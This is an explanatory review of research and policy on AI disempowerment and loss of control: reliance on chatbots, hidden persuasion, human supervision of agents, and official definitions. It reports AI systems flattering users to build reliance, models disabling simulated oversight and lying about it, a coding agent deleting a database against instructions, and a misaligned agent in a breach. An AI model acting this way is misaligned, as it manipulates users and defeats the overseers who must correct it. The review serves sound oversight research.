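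The first three rows measure the potential for disempowerment, not confirmed harm. A doctor could disempower her patients, because they depend on her knowledge, but she does not if she acts in their interests. For the last three rows, Sharma and colleagues looked for evidence of actual harm in the conversations. Some users sent a message that Claude had drafted, then regretted it and made remarks such as "it wasn't me". These figures probably miss some harm, because many other users may have regretted a message without returning to tell the chatbot.

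About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion. The figure was less than 1 per cent for conversations about software development, which made up roughly 40 per cent of all use. In the worst cases, Claude agreed with users that they were the victims of a conspiracy, or wrote their romantic messages word for word over dozens of exchanges.

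Rates this low are sensitive to small errors. Opus came within one severity level of a human rater more than 95 per cent of the time, but this is a fairly loose test on a four-level scale. If it rated even 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, those errors would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076 per cent rate. On the other hand, the first stage of screening discarded a little over a tenth of the conversations it should have kept. Sharma and colleagues caution against treating their figures as precise.

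At the rate found in the study, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. The study examined each conversation separately, so it cannot show how many people that would affect. If the risk were the same in every conversation, someone who had 500 a year would have about a 32 per cent chance of at least one such conversation. If most cases instead involved a small group of vulnerable users, nearly everyone else would face almost no risk.

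### Rising rates and favourable ratings

Anthropic keeps most conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues tracked changes over time in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent.

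Users had begun to talk more about high-risk subjects, but that doesn't fully explain the increase, because the rate also rose within those subjects. The increase roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models, though it was too gradual for the releases alone to explain it. Users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude. Or better models may have given people fewer basic mistakes to complain about, so that a larger share of the ratings came from people who wanted personal advice. The trend is therefore weak evidence that AI was becoming more disempowering.

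Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. They also rated conversations above average when they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values. People may notice a message they regret sending more easily than a false belief.

This could matter because developers use people's preferences to train their models. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores possible answers during training, on 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. When they picked the highest-scoring answer from as many as 32, the share of disempowering answers changed little. Training with this model would probably not remove the problem, but the test gives little reason to think it would make the problem much worse.

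Sharma and colleagues argue that competition could make individual cases affect society as a whole. They expect people who work with AI to compete with people who work alone before AI systems compete with people directly. Suppose speechwriters who accept AI drafts without much thought can produce three times as many speeches as those who write their own. Politicians may hire them even if the speeches express the writers' and politicians' values less well, and public debate would gradually change. The study does not test whether this happens. Its highest rates come from advice about relationships, which has little to do with running institutions. It also would not count a programmer who installs AI-written code without reading it, because this doesn't distort the programmer's values or beliefs about the world beyond the code.

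### An adviser whose influence grows

Some safety researchers have hoped that an AI system would be safe if it could only give advice, since people could always ignore the advice. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) mathematically models what happens if people become less likely to ignore the advice the longer they use the system.

In the model, a person's reliance, written ε, is the share of decisions in which they do what the adviser directs. In the rest, they do what they would have done anyway. After each round,

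new ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

where η is how strongly the adviser's message builds reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. With ε = 0.2, η = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the new value is 0.19 + 0.08, or 0.27. The person followed a fifth of the advice before this message and will follow more than a quarter of it afterwards.

Oberman measures disempowerment by taking what the person could originally have attained alone and subtracting what they can now attain with the adviser, judged by their original goals. The difference has three parts:

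disempowerment = displacement + lost guarantee − credit for good advice

Suppose a woman planning her retirement could have secured 80 points alone. After a year, an adviser has steered her into investments that are hard to sell, so she could secure only 70 even if she stopped listening. This loss of 10 is the displacement. She also follows much of the advice without checking it, and could count on only 45 if the adviser gave her the worst possible advice from now on. This further loss of 25 is the lost guarantee. The advice is fairly good, though, and she can expect 60, so the adviser gets a credit of 15. Her disempowerment is 10 + 25 − 15 = 20, the difference between the 80 she could have secured alone and the 60 she can now expect.

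With excellent advice she might expect 90, and the index would be −10. She would be better off than if she had never used the adviser, but would still have lost 25 points of protection against bad advice. A person can therefore score well on this index despite having lost control. Davidson and Kulveit's dispute over aligned AI was partly about a similar issue, whether welfare and control are the same thing.

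The adviser in the model wants approval, and reliant users give the same answer a higher rating. In Oberman's numerical example, a flattering message lowers the adviser's approval by 0.1 points now. When sent to a new user, it also raises reliance by 0.01, which adds 0.01 points of approval in every later round. The adviser values each round's approval 5 per cent less than the previous round's. The extra approval is worth about 0.097 points over a 15-round relationship, which is less than the 0.1 points lost, and about 0.102 points over 16 rounds, which is more. An adviser with the same aims would therefore be honest over 15 rounds and manipulative over 16.

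If the relationship never ended and reliance never faded, the adviser would send 64 flattering messages and stop once the user followed about 47 per cent of its advice. A safety test that examined one message at a time would find little wrong. Capping reliance would limit the lost guarantee, and wiping the adviser's influence every 15 rounds would remove its reason to flatter, but neither measure would get the woman's money out of the bad investments. Oberman also points out that the people who enforce a cap across society would be using AI advisers themselves.

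These results follow from assumptions that nobody has measured. The higher ratings in *Who's in Charge?* are consistent with reliance increasing approval, but do not show that it does. The model also leaves out one of the main benefits of advice, which is that people can learn from it and make better plans of their own. If they often do, following an adviser for a year could leave them better able to manage without one.

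### Open and hidden persuasion

AI can be very persuasive when people discuss a subject with it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments. In the first three, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The table shows how much each kind of persuader changed their ratings, compared with a chat unrelated to politics.

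| Persuader | Average shift (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | About 13 |

The debaters included four world champions, and the researchers paid them to prepare. AI's main advantage seems to have been speed. It replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. It also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were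 false.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, while talking to AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

Most of the effect wore off. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the shift caused by AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the shift caused by people was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor people had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate after about four and a half months.

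In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested hidden persuasion by a chatbot that people were using for their own purposes. They built the chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, one group spent eight weeks with a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The others kept the ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

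The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. The hidden persuasion shifted support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, while the open conversation shifted it by about 21. The margin of error for the 1-point estimate ranged from 1.6 points opposite to the intended direction to 3.7 points in the intended direction, so the hidden persuasion may have had no effect on that question.

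The hidden version had few chances to influence views on basic income. Although people in that group held 92,308 conversations, 40 per cent of participants never encountered the subject, even after Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. This explains only part of the gap, as a passing remark is also much weaker than a sustained argument. If all the change came from the 60 per cent who did encounter the subject, their views moved by about 0.06 standard deviations on average, only a sixth of the effect of the open conversation.

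The two groups' results are compatible because they measured different things. Hackenburg and colleagues measured how much AI persuades people who discuss a subject with it, while Velez and colleagues also measured how often such discussions arise. If AI shifts people by 13 points but only 5 per cent of voters have the conversation, average opinion moves by 0.65 points, and most of that fades within months.

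If one company pushed millions of users in the same direction, even a small shift could decide a close election. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that when every campaign depends on the same few models, their developers could gain influence by choosing which positions the models will argue for. But Velez and colleagues argue that a company would have to persuade people openly to have much effect, which users and regulators could notice more easily. This protection would weaken if people regularly asked chatbots how to vote, as many already ask them whether to leave a partner.

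### Employees who supervise AI

At work, people may have to judge AI output many times a day. Armstrong and Shah (2026) report in *Humans in the Loop* that a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studied more than 20 companies in health care, retail, finance and manufacturing. The group interviewed executives, managers and employees between 2023 and 2025, according to MIT Sloan, the institute's business school. Where companies used generative AI, employees increasingly supervised tasks instead of doing them.

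The investment firm MFS wanted AI to draft client proposals from material its experts had already approved, and staff to correct the drafts. Field staff at an insurance company used to search manuals for the rules on insuring a property, and the company planned to have them review an AI summary instead. Some customer service workers now watch a chatbot talk to customers.

The researchers found no consistent effect on the skills employees needed. Some tools let beginners do harder work, while others required as much expertise as before to check the results. Armstrong and Shah warn that people can complete a task with AI without retaining any knowledge of it, and may be tempted to hand in impressive work they do not understand. They also stress that employers have considerable choice in how they use AI, which is some evidence against the idea that competition forces every company to use it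 the same way.

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) adds interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. The companies described few layoffs but less hiring, which resembles the first stage of Drago and Laine's "pyramid replacement". Hiring less could also create a shortage of supervisors later, because senior people who can spot a bad draft usually learned how by writing drafts as juniors. Companies that use Claude are not typical of all employers, though, and neither set of interviews measured how many of AI's mistakes employees caught.

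EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (October 2026) reported the MIT study alongside *Gradual Disempowerment* and rightly called the workplace evidence "narrower". An employee who supervises AI effectively may have more influence than one who did the same work by hand.

### Whether supervisors catch errors

People supervise AI much less well when its failures aren't obvious. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a fault that made the automatic checks fail, and sometimes had a silent defect that the checks didn't detect. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, even when highly confident in their judgement.

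The researchers recorded where participants looked, what they clicked and how attentive they felt. Some participants felt vigilant and appeared to be checking the code, but ran only general checks that could not have exposed the defect. Others found evidence of the defect but misread it. An employer who only confirmed that staff had opened and reviewed each file would have missed the problem.

In interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held before their experiment, one regular AI user reported no longer checking the system's work after seeing it do a good job. Another became careful again only when an AI cited an article that did not exist. According to EconoTimes, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi warn in a position paper that repeated requests for approval can also make people pay less attention, and that long periods of automation may erode the skills needed for supervision.

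Experts can still notice problems that AI misses. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments in which AI agents ran the equipment and analysed the results with a human scientist. The scientist detected 12, 12 and 26 per cent of the errors made by one group of agents. These shares were low partly because the agents caught many errors themselves. But the scientist could tell when a result made no physical sense. In one case the scientist noticed that the measurements had drifted towards the wrong crystal structure, which led two agents to find and correct a bias in how they were collecting data. The agents were better at tracing faults through code and logs.

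*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 AI agent systems in use, of which 74 per cent relied mainly on people to evaluate their work and 68 per cent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. It also cites a test in which two systems were almost equally accurate, but people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's work and 29.6 per cent of the other's to reach the same reliability. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to how much human effort a system will need. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing finished work is not enough, and that people need to supervise agents while they are acting.

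Supervision can become less effective even as results improve. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 100 wrong, and staff catch 80 of the errors and miss 20. A better system gets only 10 wrong, but staff have grown used to approving its work and catch just 4. Only 6 errors now get through, so a manager who counts complaints sees progress, and nobody has reason to notice that staff are catching a smaller share of the errors. If an update then caused the system to make 100 errors again, staff who still caught only 40 per cent would miss 60 of them, rather than the 20 they missed originally.

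### From individual reliance to institutional control

An institution can stay under control even when its staff rely on AI. An agency whose clerks approve almost everything the AI recommends can still correct its mistakes if auditors examine a sample of cases, courts hear appeals and the minister can change supplier. Officials can also struggle to control software when no chatbot has distorted their beliefs or values, as happened with Michigan's benefits software.

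How many errors get through an institution's checks depends heavily on whether those checks rely on the same AI. Suppose a clerk, an auditor and an appeals officer each miss 40 per cent of errors. If each misses errors independently of the others, 6.4 per cent get past all three (0.4³). If all three follow one model's advice and miss the same errors, 40 per cent do. Studies of individual users cannot measure this difference, because they do not follow a decision through an institution.

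Most studies of how people supervise AI don't take place where the decisions matter. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that the research consists mostly of controlled studies of artificial tasks, or of conceptual argument. Kulveit and colleagues have proposed tracking AI's role in major company decisions, policy and the law. This would show how much institutions use AI but not whether they still control it, since a court could use AI in every case and still overrule it whenever necessary.

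An institution can measure effective control by planting errors. Armstrong and Shah suggest that employers plant errors to reward vigilant staff, and the same method could also be used to estimate how many real errors get through. Suppose an agency adds 50 known errors to its AI system's decisions, and staff catch 20 of them, or 40 per cent. If staff also catch 6 real errors, there were probably about 15 in total, so they missed about 9. This assumes that real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones. The silent defects in the programming experiment suggest that some would be harder to spot, so staff may well have missed more.

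Agencies could also switch the AI off for a day, with warning, and time how long staff take to restore a basic service. They could record how often officials overrule the system, whether they were right to, and whether overruling it changed the decision. To find out whether AI caused any decline, researchers would need to follow the same offices for several years and introduce AI into some earlier than others, ideally choosing the early offices at random. If the early offices caught fewer planted errors each year and took longer to recover in each drill, while the others showed neither change, reliance on AI would be reducing the institution's ability to correct itself.

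## How governments and companies define loss of control

How governments and AI developers define "loss of control" partly determines whether any institution has to run such tests. Most definitions they have adopted describe an AI system that escapes its operators' control. These definitions cover takeover but largely leave out cases where people gradually become unable to run their own institutions.

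### Active and passive loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an evidence review that governments set up after the 2023 AI Safety Summit, separates two kinds of loss of control. In active loss of control, AI systems undermine human control, for instance by hiding what they do or resisting shutdown. In passive loss of control, people delegate important decisions to AI systems that are too opaque, complex or fast for anyone to oversee properly. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) adds that people may do this because they face competition or trust the systems too much. The imaginary government is a passive case. *AI 2027* combines the two, because Agent-5 deceives the committee while the committee hands it more and more work.

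The 2025 report defined loss of control as AI operating outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) changed the second condition, so that regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible". The new wording is a little wider because it covers cases where the path is clear but extremely costly, such as a government being able to stop a system only by shutting down half the country's data centres.

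Both versions keep the phrase "outside of anyone's control", which excludes power concentration and most dependence on a supplier. An AI system that obeys ten executives is under their control, and a supplier can usually still change the system its customers depend on.

The 2026 edition sets passive loss of control aside in a footnote that refers readers to a section on human autonomy. That section is mostly about individuals, including their critical thinking and attachment to chatbots. Bengio and colleagues mention that many small losses of autonomy might add up across institutions until they cross a threshold, but they call this "highly speculative" and say researchers lack methods to detect or measure it. The writing group knew of the argument, since its members included Douglas, Duvenaud, Kasirzadeh and Davidson.

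### What the 2026 report says about likelihood

Bengio and colleagues give no probability for active loss of control. Some of the experts they cite consider human extinction plausible. Others think AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time. The two groups disagree about how capable AI will become, how it will tend to behave and where people will use it.

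Those disagreements match three conditions that Bengio and colleagues think a loss of control would require. A system must be able to undermine control, tend to use that ability, and operate in a setting that gives it the chance. That chance depends on how important the system's task is, what it can access and what it has permission to do. Earlier delegation therefore matters even to active loss of control. For example, a ministry that lets AI send payments without approval has given it an important task and broad permissions.

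The report concluded that current systems lacked the abilities needed, but it relied on evidence published before December 2025. At that time, agents reliably failed at long tasks, although the length of task they could handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

By September 2026 Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the report and co-chairs the UN General Assembly's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, was more worried. He said that the breach of Hugging Face that summer had combined a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as people being unable to "reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system. This is broader than Bengio's other definition, because it includes a lapse that people could quickly correct. According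 to the panel's summary of its full brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the panel gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control and describes misaligned agents as only one possible route.

### Apollo Research's three degrees

Because these definitions differ so much, officials may struggle to tell an early warning from a minor problem. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, proposed a scale with three degrees of loss of control (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025). The researchers based it on a review of 130 works, in which they found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions. Only 12 of these were concrete enough for them to estimate an economic cost.

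| Degree | Harm | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Limited and easy to contain | A coding agent deletes a company's database despite instructions to change nothing |
| Bounded loss of control | Very great, but people can contain it, perhaps at high cost | An AI system locks staff out of critical infrastructure, and they slowly recover it |
| Strict loss of control | Maximal and permanent | Human extinction |

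Stix and colleagues draw the line between deviation and loss of control at about $1.4 billion of damage, which is a 2011 US government threshold for a national-level cyberattack, adjusted for inflation. Of the 12 scenarios, eight were bounded loss of control and four were strict loss of control.

The scale is meant to combine severity (how many people suffer and how badly) with persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). But Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for both, so every scenario falls on one diagonal line. Their graph therefore has no place for a harm that is permanent but low in cost, as permanent relative disempowerment could be. They left human disempowerment out because it was too uncertain for their method, and they list how to quantify it as an open question.

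Their account of how a loss of control might begin is closer to the argument about erosion. They describe a "state of vulnerability", in which a sufficiently capable AI system has enough access, resources and permissions to cause a loss of control, or could get them without further help. This state can arise when people under competitive pressure give AI important work, or when an AI system gets around the limits on what it may do.

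Everything may work normally until a "catalyst" occurs. This may be misalignment or what Stix and colleagues call a pure malfunction, a fault unrelated to the system's goals. As an example, they cite older GPT models that explained the word "distribute" when a user asked about the string "SolidGoldMagikarp". Such a fault is harmless in a chatbot, but a comparable one in a system that controls a power grid could cause a bounded or a strict loss of control, so a catalyst does not always lead to the most severe degree.

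In between, loss of control may be "suspended". Safeguards may be holding the system back, or it may still be gathering resources, and people may not know which. Stix and colleagues call this a creeping problem, because it may be hard to say when people lost control.

They argue that most paths from a state of vulnerability eventually lead to loss of control, because nobody can rule out a fault forever. But that depends on the risk staying high. If the chance of a catalyst were 2 per cent every year, the chance of at least one in 50 years would be about 64 per cent. If safety work halved the annual chance each year, the total chance would stay below 4 per cent indefinitely.

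The definition also describes what the AI can do and leaves out what people can still do. Suppose two ministries give the same system the same permissions, but only one keeps trained staff who can pay pensions by hand. Both are equally vulnerable under this definition, although the one with the trained staff would recover much faster.

### Laws and company frameworks

Developers can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code has the broadest wording of the main legal texts, covering risks from people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the rest of the definition, which lists possible sources such as deception, self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to changed goals, but not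 people's reliance on a model.

Read literally, the code would cover a model that cheats on a test, because its user could not reliably direct it. Stix and colleagues doubt that the code's drafters meant this. The code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant effect on the EU market and be able to spread at scale.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, includes loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers of the most advanced models must report. The law does not define loss of control, and developers have to report it only if it causes death or bodily injury. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Developers normally have 15 days to report an incident.

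New York's legislature first passed a broader version of its RAISE Act in 2025. That version counted a model acting on its own, without a user's request, as a safety incident if this was evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. Later amendments brought the law close to California's. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

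A federal bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal lists seven forms of loss of control, all of them actions by an AI system, such as ignoring instructions and subverting shutdown.

AI companies mostly define loss of control by what their models can do. Chin points out that their assessments typically cover sudden but not gradual loss of control.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical capability, hacking, and AI that can improve itself. In November 2026, the company added safety cases and two reviews, one before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework covers abilities that could help a model "undermine human control", as Stix and colleagues note. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy comes closest to addressing dependence on AI. Its 2026 version includes systems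 that people rely on heavily and that have wide access to sensitive assets, because such systems would have more opportunity for sabotage.

### A department that cannot leave its supplier

Suppose a government department can no longer work without the company that supplies its AI. The staff who knew the job have left, no other supplier could take over within a year, and the model has done everything its developer intended. None of these texts would require anyone to report the situation.

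| Text | What it covers | Why the department falls outside |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Serious incidents, such as deaths, breaches of fundamental rights or irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | There has been no incident |
| California's SB 53 | Loss of control that injures or kills someone, and some other grave incidents | Nobody has come to harm |
| New York's RAISE Act | Incidents much like California's | Nobody has come to harm |
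| OpenAI's framework | Dangerous abilities in its models | The model's abilities have not changed |
| Google's framework | Dangerous abilities, including those that could undermine control | The model is not undermining anyone |
| Anthropic's policy | Dangerous abilities and opportunities for sabotage | Reliance matters only as part of the risk of sabotage |

The EU code is the least clear case. The department has arguably lost one of the abilities in the code's definition, because it cannot shut the model down without stopping its own services. But the supplier can still direct and modify the model. The definition is also meant to identify which risks developers should assess, and it does not make dependence a reportable incident.

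All these duties also fall on the model's developer. A developer in California may not know that a department abroad has lost its experienced staff, particularly if another company built the department's software. The department's managers know, but none of the six texts requires them to report anything.

Someone may still report such a problem under older rules. Michigan's auditor reported much the same problem with the state's Deloitte-run benefits system without needing a definition of AI or loss of control. Such findings are useful, but they depend on an auditor deciding to investigate.

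### The case for a narrow definition

Developers can test for active loss of control. They can tell a model that it is about to be shut down, give it a chance to disable the shutdown mechanism, and repeat the test on the next model. Bengio and colleagues describe laboratory tests in which models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. If a regulator sets a limit on such behaviour, it is clear which company has to meet it.

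A narrow definition also reserves emergency plans for the most serious cases. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) favours the 2026 report's wording because that wording limits the response to catastrophic risks, which need different and more urgent treatment. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* goes further, considering only power-seeking AI and arguing that a system that resists correction is much harder to recover from than one that is merely unpredictable. Stix and colleagues worry that people will stop taking the term seriously if officials use it for every mishap.

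These advantages are smaller than they look. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so passing a shutdown test is weaker evidence than it used to be. The narrow idea is also not very precise. An AI policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called loss of control "poorly defined to date". The paper points out that a chatbot that gets around a single safeguard has technically escaped control.

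### The case for a broad definition

Under the narrow definition, a government could lose the ability to run any of its departments without recording an incident. By the time somebody was hurt, the trained staff and rival suppliers might be gone. A broad definition would let officials act while they still had those alternatives.

It would also help them look for causes outside the model. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) uses the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after a launch in unusually cold weather. One can blame the decision to launch, or a rubber seal that could not cope with the cold. The paper calls the seal's failure insufficient variety, meaning that a system has too few responses for the conditions it meets. A benefits office can fail in the same way if its AI works as intended but no one there can handle a case the AI was not built for.

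Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) make a related complaint in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They argue that by treating the Hugging Face breach mainly as a failure of alignment, the UN panel reduced a company's conduct to a technical problem and neglected corporate liability. This is partly unfair, since the panel did say that the immediate lesson was about neglected cybersecurity. But the objection applies well to the department, where the important decisions are about contracts and staffing.

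A broad definition of loss of control can include almost anything. Hospitals cannot work without electricity, for example, but nobody describes this as losing control to the power company. Regulators would need a cut-off, such as whether a department could correct or replace its AI before people suffered serious harm. They would have to set that time limit for each service, and departments would have a reason to exaggerate how well they could cope.

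Governments could define the two problems separately. They could reserve urgent incident reports for models that escape control, and require institutions to check once a year whether they could manage without their AI. Institutions would do this check because they know their own staff and contracts. The main risk of separating the problems is overlooking that an institution dependent on its AI would also find it harder to stop a model that misbehaved.

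### Measuring societal control

Most existing measures track AI systems and the harm they do. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has proposed warning levels from 0 to 5, according to *Signals in the Noise*. The levels depend on how far a system has departed from its authorised limits and whether its operator can still return it to a safe state, so the department would stay at the bottom of this scale. From 2027 California is also due to publish anonymised summaries of the incidents that developers report, but these will leave out the department for the same reason.

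Several measures would say more about people's ability to direct, correct or stop their institutions, but governments collect few of them.

| What to measure | Who collects it |
|---|---|
| How many organisations use AI | Statistical agencies, including the US Census Bureau |
| How well people work without AI | Researchers, in occasional studies |
| How hard a supplier would be to replace | EU financial regulators, for banks and similar firms |
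| How long an office needs to restore a service without AI | Apparently nobody, as a matter of routine |
| How often officials overrule AI, and whether it changes the outcome | Apparently nobody, across a whole government |

AI use is the easiest thing to count but the least informative, and measuring skill reveals more. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6 per cent lower after several months of working with it. They also mention "reliance drills", in which an organisation tests whether its staff depend too heavily on AI. A government could combine drill results from many offices into a national figure, but this would show only how staff performed, not whether voters or courts could change what those offices did. The index that Turan is helping to develop is meant to measure this wider influence.

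Banking may offer the best model for measuring dependence. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers. For suppliers that support critical functions, firms must also record how easily they could replace them and plan how they would leave. Regulators collect the registers, so they can see when many banks rely on the same company. The rules cover AI services and other software, and they apply even if nothing has gone wrong.

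A finance ministry could ask every government department the same questions. The answers would show which departments share suppliers and which lack exit plans, but a department might be wrong about its own abilities. For example, Michigan says it can now manage without Deloitte, and a drill would be the surest way to check.
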